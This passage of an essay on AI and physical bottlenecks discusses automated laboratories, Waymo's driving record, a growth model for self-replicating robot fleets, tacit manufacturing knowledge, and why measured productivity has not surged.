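These records support the pace claim for medicine as companies and regulators run it today. If a superintelligence began work on a drug in the first year of Amodei's five to ten years of rapid progress, and the drug moved at rentosertib's pace, it would probably still be in trials when the period ended. But the records do not show that trials must take this long, because most of the delay comes from capacity and organization.

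### Laboratories that run experiments in parallel

Before human trials, researchers are freer to run experiments at the same time. The automated laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks ran with GPT-5 tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Testing one mixture an hour, day and night, would have taken more than four years. The laboratory ran thousands of reactions at once, though each was no faster than usual.

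People still had to handle the reagents and improve the laboratory's procedures. The problem they had chosen also suited automation, because a machine can easily measure a glowing protein and each mixture needs only a tiny amount of liquid. Doing the same with 6,000 mice would take an enormous amount of space, staff and money.

In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University found another way to reduce waiting, using an automated laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow in different colours. Such systems usually mix the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish and then measure the result. The new system continuously changes the mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time and used fewer chemicals. This supports the reply to Kelly that researchers can learn more from each experiment,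 although the method works only for reactions that can run in a flowing liquid.

Automation can also produce results faster than people can check them. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. In a dispute that lasted months, other chemists examined the data and argued that the laboratory had misidentified many of the materials and made nothing new.

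### What Waymo learned by driving

Self-driving cars face a similar problem, because the situations that matter most are rare. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026, its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

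It takes a great many miles to establish such a record. If human drivers cause deaths at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous car would drive $m$ miles without one is

$$e^{-\lambda m}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated that a car with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so Waymo has driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of injuries.

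A single car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 450 years to cover 100 million miles. Waymo did it within a few years by using thousands of cars. As with the mixtures at Ginkgo, Waymo avoided most of the wait by spending money on more machines.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city. The same month, it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

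Engineers can simulate a power cut, but first someone has to think of the details that will confuse a self-driving car. In the Taipei Times, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives a similar example from the board game Go. Years after AI had beaten the best human players, researchers found that an amateur could reliably defeat top programs by steering them into unusual positions. A more capable system might reason through strange situations, as a human driver does, without having seen something similar before.

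Waymo's seventeen-year history is therefore mixed evidence about physical limits, because for much of that time the software could not drive well enough to make use of a large fleet. Noah Smith notes on Noahpinion that long-distance trucking still employs slightly more Americans than it did a decade ago, even though AI has begun to outdo mathematicians.

### Robots that build robots

A large supply of robots could relieve many of these shortages by working in laboratories, factories and clinics. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. That growth is steady but far slower than that of AI computing. Companies that make humanoid and other general-purpose robots are growing faster from a much smaller base. The Chinese company AgiBot produced its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and its 5,000th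 that December.

Robot production could speed up a great deal if robots did the work of making more robots. Suppose a robot costs $c$, lasts $L$ years and does work worth $y$ a year after running costs. If its owners spend everything it earns on new robots, the number of robots grows each year by a fraction of about

$$g = \frac{y}{c} - \frac{1}{L}$$

If a robot costs 30,000 dollars, lasts five years and earns 10,000 dollars a year, reinvesting its earnings in more robots would increase their number by 13 percent a year, giving 3.5 times as many after a decade. If better software let the same machine earn 30,000 dollars a year, the number would grow by 80 percent a year, giving more than 350 times as many. Smarter AI could therefore increase physical capacity without any improvement in the machines.

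Smith gives two further reasons for optimism. Cheap batteries have made it much easier to power machines that move around, and the computer controlling a robot doesn't have to be inside it, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

The formula assumes that factories can supply every part at the same price, however many robots people order. If robots could make everything except a precision gearbox, and the supply of gearboxes grew by 10 percent a year, robot production could not grow faster than that for long. Engineers might design a robot that needs simpler gears, or build more gearbox factories. How quickly they could do either depends partly on knowledge that nobody has written down.

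### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Smith writes that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. On a mirror a metre wide, that bump would be about a billionth of a metre high, the width of a few atoms.

According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process. It depends on a vast number of small tricks that different employees know, often without realizing it. Economists call this tacit knowledge. He argues that if blueprints or a few former employees were enough to copy the process, China would have copied it by now. China has a similar advantage in refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate, because its refiners have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply.

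Smith thinks AI could make this knowledge much easier to acquire. An American refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. The refinery could then quickly test the changes AI suggests and keep the ones that work.

Frey doubts that this would work so well. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories in person because they could not learn from plans how the work was organized, and rivals found Toyota's methods hard to copy because they depended on the company's routines and culture. Workers who know they are being recorded may keep their best tricks to themselves. Frey adds that European privacy law would restrict recording on that scale, and that some kinds of judgement may be impossible to digitize.

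The legal objection is the weakest, because laws differ between countries and a company could pay workers to agree. A bigger problem for Smith's plan is that an American refinery can record only its own workers, who do not know the Chinese tricks. Its AI would have to discover those tricks by experiment, and every test uses material and time on the production line. Sensors would help Zeiss more, since its employees already have the knowledge.

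AI could still make each experiment more useful. A chemical plant changes slightly from hour to hour, and a system that tracks thousands of measurements could learn from variations too small for workers to notice. Measuring how many years a new refinery with such a system needs to match Chinese costs could settle the disagreement. If it took four years instead of forty, that would be strong evidence for Smith.

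### Why output has not surged

So far, these changes have made little visible difference to the economy as a whole. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is about the average rate since 1947.

This figure measures the sale of goods and services, so it leaves out much of what AI has discovered. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to it, and a new drug adds nothing until patients can buy it. Even large gains can be hard to see. Software developers are roughly one in a hundred American workers, so if AI let all of them do the same work in half the time, it would save only about 0.5 percent of the country's working hours.

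One explanation for the modest growth is that companies have been slow to adopt AI. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions. The electrification of American factories lends this explanation some support. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around the motors. The most capable AI agents are only months old, and few companies have reorganized around them yet.

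Physical bottlenecks could have the same effect, as Kording and Marinescu's saturation model predicts. For example, AI may save an architect a week of work, but the concrete will take just as long to set. The drug trials are good evidence that this happens in medicine, but they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

The third possibility is that extra intelligence adds little to most work. Clifford Sosin, also quoted by Smith, believes that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He argues that a smarter reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts but does not produce new facts. His view fits poorly with software, where a better model made people 1.8 times as fast at the same task in METR's pilot. He could still be right about decisions such as which product to launch, where even the best manager has to guess.

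All three explanations predict modest growth at first, so total output cannot distinguish between them. They make different predictions about companies that already use AI heavily.

| Explanation | Heavy users in office work | Heavy users in physical work | Effect of giving them a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Large gains | Large gains | Further gains in both |
| Physical bottlenecks | Large gains | Small gains | Further gains, mostly in office work |
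| Low returns to intelligence | Small gains | Small gains | Little change |

If physical work is the bottleneck, companies should also be paying more for whatever is scarce, such as laboratory time, places in clinical trials or skilled electricians. Slow adoption alone would not raise those prices.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and researchers could match the answers with each firm's output and working hours. The comparison could mislead, because well-run companies may both adopt AI early and grow faster for other reasons. A large company could avoid that problem by giving a new model to randomly chosen offices and factories six months before the rest.
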